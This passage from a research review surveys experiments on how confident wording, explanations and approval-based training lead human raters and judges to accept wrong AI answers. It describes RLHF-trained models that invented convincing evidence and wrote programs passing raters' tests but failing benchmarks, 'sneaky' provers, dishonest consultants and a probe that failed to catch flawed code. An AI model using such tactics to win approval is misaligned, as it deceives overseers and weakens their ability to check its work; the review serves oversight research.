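Hosking and colleagues also showed crowdworkers some outputs next to the wrong prompt. The crowdworkers marked these outputs as less factual, although the instructions asked them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A bad impression of one quality apparently affected their judgment of another. Throughout the experiments, the crowdworkers marked whether errors were present and other raters scored quality, but nobody reported how confident they were. The results are therefore evidence that assertive wording increases false approvals, but not that it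 makes raters more confident in them.

### Length and stated certainty

To measure trust directly, Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 people online and asked each to judge 40 AI answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions. In the part of the study that varied the wording, 179 of them saw answers in nine versions, which combined three levels of stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and answers without an explanation had a median of nine. The researchers rotated the versions so that each question appeared about equally often in every form.

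People trusted an answer more when it sounded more confident. They also trusted it more when the explanation was longer, but length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, where 0.5 is chance. The data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to this ability as if it did.

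Stated certainty can still be useful if it reflects what the model knows. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, with "not sure" for low values and "sure" for high ones. In those ratings, people's trust was better calibrated than with ordinary explanations, and it better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

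The people who answered multiple-choice questions didn't choose better answers as a result. Across those experiments, they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. They didn't know enough to replace the answers they doubted with better ones. This limitation matters less in oversight, because a rater with well-placed doubts can escalate an answer without knowing how to correct it.

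### When the AI displays its confidence

A label or number can express confidence without changing the rest of the answer. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles. After answering each puzzle on their own, people saw advice from an "AI", marked with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The "AI" was a script that recommended the right answer for ten puzzles. The label matched the advice on eight puzzles (high for right advice, low for wrong), was reversed on seven, and was medium on five.

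People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the labels suited the advice and by only 2 when they didn't. Wrong advice did the most harm when it had a high-confidence label. One measure compares how often people abandoned a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. It was 0.14 when the wrong advice had a low-confidence label and 0.46 when it had a high-confidence one. But people also often ignored right advice that had a low-confidence label.

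All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, and Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that learning or the difficulty of particular puzzles may have influenced the results. They also had people rate their confidence in their own answers on a four-point scale, but used these ratings only as part of a score for appropriate reliance. The main results therefore cover accuracy and agreement, not whether people who followed confident wrong advice felt sure of their answers.

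People may not notice when an AI's displayed confidence is misleading. In an experiment from *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of people who worked with an overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident. This group's rate of relying on the AI when it was wrong was 41%, compared with 28% for people who worked with a well-calibrated AI. Accurate confidence scores don't necessarily help either. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports that displaying the AI's confidence improved neither people's own calibration nor their performance.

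The clearest evidence about people's own confidence comes from *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which 270 people predicted other people's incomes, first in 40 cases alone, then in 40 with an AI that displayed its confidence, and then in 40 alone again. While people worked with the AI, their confidence in their own predictions moved towards the confidence it displayed, and this shift persisted after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on whether each prediction was right reduced the shift.

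If a rater adopts the model's confidence, an overconfident model can lead the rater to escalate fewer of its errors for a second check, without making the rater any better at the task.

Presentation can also change verdicts without changing confidence. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested how labels attributing an argument to a human, an AI or both affected judgments of its logic. The labels biased judgments of fallacious arguments, but confidence stayed fairly stable across labels. Confidence was also about the same whether or not an argument contained a fallacy, so it was of little use for spotting errors.

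### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

An explanation can make people more willing to accept any answer, or it can help them separate right answers from wrong ones. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to measure how often people accept right answers and wrong answers separately.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) varied the explanations shown with AI answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering),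 a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation defending the answer, or a two-sided explanation arguing for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
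| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Both raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points, while one-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points and traces didn't raise it at all. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was wider with every type of explanation than with none. False trust, their term for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation.

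The two-sided explanation had the lowest false approval rate, 7 points below the rate for the answer alone. But each rate is based on about 100 verdicts, and a difference of up to about 14 points could easily arise by chance in samples of that size. The result is a reason to test two-sided explanations on more people, but it doesn't establish that they work.

People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. When they called a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and 56% of their verdicts were right, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't find it helpful. Because people's own ratings determined these groups, the comparison can't show that finding a trace helpful caused the worse verdicts. Palod and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each verdict, but their main results cover only acceptance, accuracy and helpfulness.

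*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports people's own confidence. Its 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a class, or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

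The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI significantly more often than the prediction alone did, but persuasive ones didn't. The mildly persuasive style came close to a significant increase, and Marusich and colleagues suggest that people may have found the extreme style unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which may explain why accuracy didn't improve.

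They also found no evidence that explanations changed how closely people's confidence tracked their accuracy. This counts against the idea that a persuasive explanation generally makes people surer of their errors. But people rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, which can't show whether they were overconfident in absolute terms. They also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which raters often don't. Feedback weakened the influence of AI confidence in Li and colleagues' experiment, so it may also have limited the effect of persuasive wording here.

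Explanations can help on some tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI answered six correctly. One group of 20 saw only the AI's answers. The other three groups of 20 also saw an explanation from a language model, an explanation by a human expert, or the AI's probability for each option.

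When the AI was wrong, people shown the model's explanations rejected its answer and found the right one 47.5% of the time, compared with 36.2% for expert explanations, 35.0% for probabilities and 27.5% for the answer alone. When the AI was right, people followed it 89.2% of the time with the model's explanations and 62.5% with the answer alone. Overall accuracy was 72.5% with the model's explanations and 48.5% with the answer alone. Only the group shown the model's explanations was more accurate than the AI itself, which was right 60% of the time.

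Even in this group, people failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors. A failure could mean accepting the AI's wrong answer or rejecting it and choosing another wrong one. Participants' ratings of their trust in the AI didn't differ significantly between groups. The published ratings for this task don't include people's confidence in their own answers.

Cohen and colleagues got different results with visual puzzles in which people had to work out the missing piece of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but their confidence in their own answers barely changed, going from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81, while their accuracy stayed about the same,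 at 48.8%. Half of the explanations were heatmaps of the image and half were text, so the rise in confidence isn't purely an effect of fluent writing.

In a second puzzle experiment, with 100 people, those who saw text explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw its probabilities. The differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance.

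The contrast may arise because the evidence for an LSAT answer is in the text of the question. A reader can compare each step of an explanation with the passage and may notice where it goes wrong. A verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check. The experiments didn't test this, and they used different models for the two tasks, ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT and mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the text explanations of puzzles.

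Designers can also choose explanations to counteract misplaced trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an assistant that offers supporting explanations when a user's trust is low and counter-arguments when it is high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. The result concerns people's behaviour, not their confidence in their decisions, but it suggests that explanations help more when they don't always support the AI's answer.

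### The effect of having an answer at all

In most of these experiments, everyone sees an AI answer and only its presentation varies. Seeing an AI answer at all may matter more than how it is worded. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

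One of the experiments measured confidence. With no money at stake, people without AI declined to answer 17% of the time and had an average confidence of 29.6. People who could consult the AI declined 1% of the time and had an average confidence of 75.9, but their share of right answers was 10%, compared with 28% for people without AI. Since the confidence ratings concern people's own final answers, this is direct evidence that wrong AI advice can make people less accurate and much more confident.

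Financial incentives helped a little. Another group gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Those with access to the AI got 17% of answers right and asked for advice slightly less often, but their average confidence was still 73.5. In a later experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and people still rarely declined to answer.

Marcoccia and colleagues didn't compare different wordings of the same advice, so their results don't show that fluent wording caused the increase in confidence. The puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues also shows that an AI answer doesn't always raise confidence. Its participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and they could examine the puzzle again. The film questions gave participants nothing to examine, so those who didn't remember the scene could rely only on the AI's answer.

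### What the experiments isolate

When researchers randomly assign people to versions of an answer, differences between the people are unlikely to explain a difference in their verdicts. If the researchers also rotate the versions across questions, as Steyvers and colleagues did, the difficulty of the questions can't easily explain it either. This control is the main advantage of experiments over observing raters at work, where assertive answers may also differ from cautious ones in subject, difficulty and accuracy.

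Researchers can rarely change the wording of an answer without also changing its content. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the assertive outputs made different claims from the cautious ones. Adding an explanation also adds reasons, which may be right or wrong. The nine-word answers that Steyvers and colleagues used come closest to isolating tone, because they differed only in their stated confidence.

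The AI in these experiments is also often much less accurate than a model in normal use. In the study by Palod and colleagues, 42% of the answers accepted by the group that saw reasoning traces were wrong, but the researchers had made half of the answers wrong. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, but the AI were right 90% of the time, only about 7% of accepted answers would be wrong. The experiments are better at showing whether wording affects verdicts than at predicting how many errors an overseer would face.

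These experiments may also understate the effect of wording. Nobody trained the models on these participants' verdicts, so the models could not learn which phrasing persuaded them, and no rival advocate tried to exploit their weaknesses.

### Ordinary users and trained raters

Most participants were members of the public who did an unfamiliar task for less than an hour. Professional raters could be less influenced by wording because they work from written guidelines, see many outputs from the same model and may learn its typical mistakes. Hosking and colleagues think that precise instructions, several examples and a knowledgeable, trained group could partly correct the tendency to let one impression affect every judgment. Similarly, people in Unkelbach's experiment who learned that easy statements were often false stopped treating ease as a sign of truth. Raters can learn this, however, only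 if they find out when they were wrong.

Even experienced raters may miss errors when the work is tiring. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) describe three academic evaluators who relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser and accepted some well-written wrong answers. All three belonged to the research team, and nobody measured their confidence, so this is weak evidence. Paid raters may face the same fatigue, along with deadlines or piecework pay that encourage quick verdicts.

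Ordinary users choose their questions, often know the context and bear the consequences of a mistake, so they have more reason than trained raters to check an answer that matters. But they often ask about things they don't know, as people did in the film experiments, and usually nobody asks them to state a verdict or consider how sure they are. None of these experiments compares trained raters with ordinary users on the same outputs, so it remains unclear which group is more influenced by wording.

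## Experiments on models trained to win approval

A model trained with RLHF, unlike those in the experiments on wording, can learn which features win approval, so its raters may see outputs tailored to their weaknesses. Wen and colleagues tested this with human raters, who also stated their confidence. Other researchers have since found serious faults in how the models were trained, so it matters which results depend on that training.

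### Tasks, training and raters

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, each question is about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and has two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model picks an option and argues for it. In the programming task, the model writes a program, which counts as correct only if it passes every benchmark test.

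Three training experiments each used a different reward. In the two reading experiments, the reward came from a model trained on human judgments. One reward model learned from people's verdicts on similar answers in Khan and colleagues' debate research, and the other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the programming experiment used a rule meant to imitate a hurried rater, which rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The rule's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two raters (0.63) and higher than that between true correctness and the verdicts (0.49).

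The raters then graded outputs from the models before and after training, on 250 questions per task. The 35 readers could see the passage throughout their three minutes, and the 10 programmers could run each program on their own tests. No rater saw the same question twice or knew which model had produced an output. Raters stated how likely each output was to be correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection.

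### False approvals before and after training

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier verdicts on the task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

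The outputs hardly became more correct, and with the Chatbot Arena reward their accuracy fell by 1.8 points. In the first reading experiment, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The false approval rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, about 100 per task, so they compare how convincing the two models' errors were, not how many errors each model made. With samples of that size, chance could plausibly produce a difference of up to about 13 points, and all three increases are larger.

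Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible or lazy raters could explain the result. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the raters in the two reading experiments and for 90% of the programmers. There were only ten programmers, so the increase in their error rate was barely significant. Readers used the full three minutes for both models. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

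The researchers also trained models with true correctness as the reward and had raters grade answers to a subset of 160 questions. Correctness improved, and false approvals increased far less than with the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, the models' explanations were generally unconvincing, and raters often chose "unsure". In programming, raters became more confident and better calibrated. This comparison suggests that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong outputs more convincing.

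### How sure the raters were when they were wrong

The confidence results, which Wen and colleagues call preliminary, differ between readers and programmers. After the models were trained, readers approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence. Programmers also approved more wrong programs, but mainly with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suspect that programmers know how hard such problems are and so hesitate to call a program free of bugs.

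Rechecking every verdict given with less than 100% confidence on this five-step scale would send most of the additional programming errors to a second check, but it would miss the additional reading errors made at full confidence. Only the reading result is clear evidence that training can increase high-confidence errors.

The programming bonus makes the raters' stated confidence hard to read, and not only for raters who guess. If a rater thinks that a verdict has probability q of being right, the expected payments in dollars are:

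- claiming 100% ($9 if right, $1 if wrong): 1 + 8q
- claiming 75% ($4 if right, $2 if wrong): 2 + 2q
- choosing "unsure" ($2 either way): 2

If q is the probability a rater assigns to their verdict being correct, claiming 100% confidence has a higher expected payment than answering "unsure" when q is above 1/8, and a higher one than claiming 75% when q is above 1/6. Raters can always pick the verdict that seems more likely, so q is never below 1/2 and claiming 100% always has the highest expected payment. A rater who feels 75% sure expects $7 for claiming 100% and $3.50 for honestly reporting 75%.

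A proper scoring rule would have paid raters the most, on average, for reporting their confidence honestly. With payments based on the Brier score and the same extremes of $9 and $1, raters would have earned the most by claiming 100% only when they were more than 87.5% confident, and by choosing "unsure" when they were less than 62.5% confident. But "unsure" would then have earned a guaranteed $7, and Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage that choice.

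Raters who claimed 100% confidence in a program may therefore have been certain, or may just have been responding to the pay. The 75% claims are more informative, because raters gave up money, on average, to make them. Some of these raters presumably had doubts, though others may have wanted to avoid the $1 payment. In the reading task, pay didn't depend on confidence, so the bonus can't explain why readers approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence.

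### How the outputs misled people

In the reading task, models invented evidence both before and after training, but the inventions became more convincing. Before training, some were nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. In one example about open-access publishing, both models defended the same wrong option. The untrained model offered only general reasoning, while the trained model presented what looked like quotations from economic studies, with figures in billions of dollars. The rater agreed with the trained model and cited the statistics as a reason.

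Other arguments selectively quoted real fragments of the passage, so a rater who looked up a quotation would find it there. The trained model's arguments also tended to stay with one option, whereas in one case the untrained model began by defending option A and ended by defending option B, which raters noticed. Causal fallacies in the trained model's arguments were harder to spot.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a rater wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. After one program passed four of a rater's tests, the rater judged it 100% correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

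The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that do one job) and more complicated branching. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. The untrained model's program was still easier to reject, because its mistake was in a short function that a rater could understand. The trained model also made fewer of the common mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

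Wen and colleagues then tried an automated check using a probe, a small classifier run on a model's internal activations. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the programs from this experiment, the probe did little better than chance. If second checks work this poorly, escalating doubtful verdicts will catch few of the errors.

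### Faults in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that much of the effect came from faults in the training setup. When they reran the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, the trained model chose the same option on about 98% of questions, which was A in some runs and B in others.

Chandna and colleagues found the likely reason in the code. During training, the model received only about the first 482 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified about 86 to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could not check the argument against the story. When the needed information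 was missing, the model being trained could do little except guess and make the guess sound convincing.

They repaired this one experiment by giving both models the full story, which required a newer language model that could handle longer texts. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

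To separate these changes, Chandna and colleagues went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the older model or the original prompts must also have contributed to the fall in accuracy. This test doesn't support their claim that the missing information alone caused the reward hacking. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow because it requires accuracy to fall. It excludes a model whose arguments become more convincing while its accuracy stays the same, although such a model could mislead raters just as well.

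The programming experiment had milder faults. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. Programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues didn't fix and rerun this experiment. Its reward came from running each program on two real tests, so unlike the reading reward, it depended partly on whether the program worked. Their critique is therefore weaker against the programming result.

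### The reply, and what remains

Wen's team replied that flawed rewards were part of the design. In their view, withholding the story from the reward model simulates raters who have no time to check a long text, and judges in earlier debate experiments didn't see the whole story either. They added that many training frameworks shorten long inputs. They also said they hadn't instructed the model to deceive or deliberately rewarded deception. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention these choices, and that the earlier judges had other sources of information.

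The reply supports the claim that nobody intended the model to mislead people reasonably well, but it only weakly supports the claim that the training followed a standard RLHF pipeline. A rater with three minutes can check some of an answer against a long passage, while a reward model that isn't given the passage can't check any of it. The setup is an extreme case of the problem that Lang and colleagues analysed, in which feedback comes from someone who sees only part of what happened.

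Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the human study, so their critique doesn't overturn its results. Readers had the passage in front of them and still approved about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers, more of them with full confidence than before the training. This is good evidence that outputs optimised to sound right can mislead people who have the means to check them, but weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such outputs. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

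The repaired accuracy also affects how many wrong answers raters approve in total. If the measured false approval rates applied to all of a model's wrong outputs, raters would approve about 22 wrong answers in every 100 outputs before training with the Chatbot Arena reward and 35 after it. On the same assumption, they would approve about 20 if the model were right 72% of the time and its errors were as convincing as those after training. A properly trained model could make each error harder to catch without increasing the number of errors raters approve. But nobody has measured how convincing the repaired model's errors are.

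### Training solutions to be easy to check

Raters can also make more errors when a model was not trained to convince them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a GPT-4-family model only for reaching the right answer to grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy improved, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible.

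OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports nearly 16,000 judgments by 75 contractors, who had at most 45 seconds per solution. The contractors were slower and made nearly twice as many errors with solutions the model wrote after being trained on correctness than with those it wrote before. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, training on correctness likewise left the explanations in the reading task unconvincing, but it made raters of programs better calibrated. This may be because people can run a program without understanding it, whereas a written solution is useful to a rater only if it is readable.

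To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learns to predict whether solutions are correct. The prover is then randomly assigned a helpful role, in which it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rates as correct, or a sneaky role, in which it is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier rates as correct. The verifier trains on these wrong solutions in later rounds, so it seldom keeps accepting the same kind of error for long.

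Contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, but the model had gained only about half as much accuracy as when trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax. Solutions written for the verifier were also easy for people to follow, even though the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size.

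The sneaky solutions became harder to judge in a pilot study with only ten contractors. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their accuracy, and Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed. The same pilot included a version closer to RLHF, in which the prover had no assigned role and earned reward for convincing the verifier. The contractors' accuracy on its solutions did not change significantly over three rounds. This is some evidence against the idea that all training for approval makes outputs more misleading. But a study of ten people could easily miss a modest effect, and the verifier kept learning from its mistakes, unlike a fixed reward model.

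The main study is more reliable. Its results cover accuracy and speed, and show that training can make people's errors more or less common, but they don't include how confident people were in those errors.

A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), nearly removes the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. Accuracy was 56.9%, against 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a method similar to that of Kirchner and colleagues. The paper has no human experiments, so it remains untested whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check.

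### Human studies since 2025

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later test of the same question. They recruited 200 people to shop with the help of a chatbot. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the products' features. Half of the participants used a model trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation (immediate feedback). The other half used a model trained on ratings given after the rater had seen the outcome of a simulated purchase. A language model gave these ratings in place of human raters.

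| Measure in the human study | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 if a person bought a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option. Before they learned the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both models, although one had served them much worse. For the model trained on immediate feedback, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's initial satisfaction and true utility, so these ratings were of little use for telling whether it had served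 people well. The correlation was significant for the other model.

The result supports the idea that training for immediate approval can hide errors from the people who give the approval. But the human study didn't include an untrained model, so it shows a difference between two ways of training, not how much worse immediate feedback made the model. Participants also couldn't check the chatbot's claims, whereas Wen and colleagues' raters had the passage or could run the program. Nor does participants' satisfaction show that they were confident, since someone may be pleased with the service while still doubting the product.

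*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, but misleading language also increased, including vague "weasel words" and unverified claims. These results don't show whether people would have believed the misleading claims.

Studies of political persuasion give a more mixed picture. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), training that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. But *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand et al., 2026) found that training on people's preferences doesn't always make a model more persuasive. The study's 835 participants stated their views on ten political issues before and after reading short texts. Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments increased the change in people's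 attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, compared with an earlier version of the model. The researchers then trained the model on pairs of arguments, one of which had changed people's minds more than the other. This step resembles RLHF but added only 0.03 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

That further training used a fixed set of existing arguments. In the kind of RLHF that Wen and colleagues used, a model tries new outputs and learns from the reward for each, so it has more opportunity to discover what persuades people. The political questions also had no right answers, so the study measured changes in attitude rather than approval of wrong answers. The result is a reason not to assume that all preference training makes a model more convincing, but it doesn't contradict the finding that some trained models' errors are harder to catch.

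## Debate and consultancy experiments that recorded judges' confidence

Researchers can study a persuasive but mistaken model without training one, by telling a person or an AI to defend a wrong answer and seeing whether a judge believes it. Debate and consultancy experiments do this with questions whose answers the researchers already know. Five of these experiments also asked judges how confident they were, so the judges' confidence can be compared directly with their accuracy. Most of the experiments on wording and training lack this comparison.

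### How the two protocols work

In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, each question concerned a science-fiction story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. There were two possible answers, one of them right, and each debater defended one. A debate went as follows:

1. The judge read the question and stated a probability for each answer.
2. Both debaters wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's.
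3. The judge commented or asked questions and gave new probabilities. The judge then either ended the debate, which made those probabilities final, or continued it at a small cost in points.
4. If the debate continued, the debaters replied one after the other, and the judge took another turn.

Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so debaters could misrepresent the story but couldn't fake quotations from it.

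In consultancy, as in debate, the judge can't see the story but can ask questions. A single consultant, with no opponent, argues for an answer the researchers pick at random, so the consultant is wrong half the time and the judge doesn't know when. Consultants had twice as much space per turn as debaters, so that judges could get as much argument and quotation per round as in a debate.

Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, a person judges a single source that knows more than they do, and nobody points out its errors or omissions. But a consultant assigned the wrong answer is told to mislead, while a model trained for approval may learn to do so as a side effect. Consultants are also assigned the wrong answer half the time, and a model in ordinary use is usually wrong less often than that. The even split makes the comparison with debate fair,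 since a judge who learned nothing would be right half the time in either.

Debate rests on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, an opponent who knows the story can expose a false claim that the judge cannot check.

### When only the advocates can read the story

In a study by Michael and colleagues, 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as advocates and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Some questions were ambiguous, and the researchers estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%.

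The expected calibration error of the final verdicts was 0.17 in consultancies and 0.11 in debates. Debate judges were overconfident only when their confidence was above 90%, while consultancy judges were also overconfident at lower confidence levels.

The judges' scores give an idea of how much this overconfidence hurt their performance. The study used a logarithmic scoring rule and deducted 0.05 for each extra round, so a judge who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1. Consultancy judges averaged −1.24. Extra rounds account for only 0.15 to 0.2 of that, so even without the deduction they scored slightly below −1, although they were right three times out of four. Their stated confidence scored worse than a constant 50% because the rule heavily penalizes near-certain errors. If they had said 74% every time, they would have averaged −0.83 before the deduction. Debate judges averaged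 −0.89, or about −0.8 without the deduction, which is better than a constant 50% would have scored but worse than the −0.63 from a constant 84%.

The harm a consultant does depends on the consultant's skill. Human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), perhaps because they caught its clumsy lies. With GPT-4 as the advocate, accuracy was about the same in debate (78%) and consultancy (80%).

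Khan and colleagues made AI advocates more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. When the judges were also AI models, this selection raised their accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies. The 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on arguments from GPT-4 Turbo, each chosen from 16 versions. They were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Most of their errors in consultancies involved consultants arguing for the wrong answer, and the judges' most common mistake was failing to get such a consultant to quote the relevant passages.

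These judges were also better calibrated in debates than in consultancies. For every confidence cut-off Khan and colleagues used, verdicts above the cut-off were more accurate in debates than in consultancies. An overseer who kept only confident verdicts would therefore still have had a higher error rate with consultancy.

In debates, Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident at the top of the scale, while Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident. Part of the difference arose because Khan and colleagues limited stated confidence to 95%, so a judge who would have said 99% had to say 95%. But Michael and colleagues' judges would have looked overconfident even under that limit, because their verdicts at 95% or more were right only 88% of the time. Khan and colleagues' judges had also passed a selection test, had several weeks of practice, and couldn't end a debate early.

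### Judges who stopped too early

Khan and colleagues fixed every debate at three rounds partly because Michael and colleagues had linked some of their judges' mistakes to stopping early. In 25% of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had decided after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge had changed sides and stopped immediately, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. For consultancy, the shares were 8% and 4%. Only about 24 debate verdicts were wrong in all, so early stopping accounts for roughly eight of them.

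The scoring rule gives judges less reason to continue as they become more confident. A judge who thinks an answer is 95% likely expects to lose 0.29 points to the remaining uncertainty. Another round deducts 0.05 points, so it is worthwhile only if the judge expects it to remove more than about 17% of that loss. At 99%, the expected loss is 0.08 points, and another round would have to remove about 62% of it. A judge who is mistakenly 99% sure is therefore likely to stop before hearing the reply that could have corrected the mistake. Raters who are short of time face much the same trade-off, even without a points system.

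Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for one more round after the first round and after any change of mind. This rule applies even when the judge has no doubts, unlike escalating doubtful verdicts. They also suggest a larger reward for accuracy, but that would help less when a judge already feels certain.

An extra round wouldn't have fixed most of the errors. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument (a verdict could have several causes). In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Judges benefit from more time only if they know what to ask for. Their skill varied a lot, and the best two were right in all 36 debates they judged.

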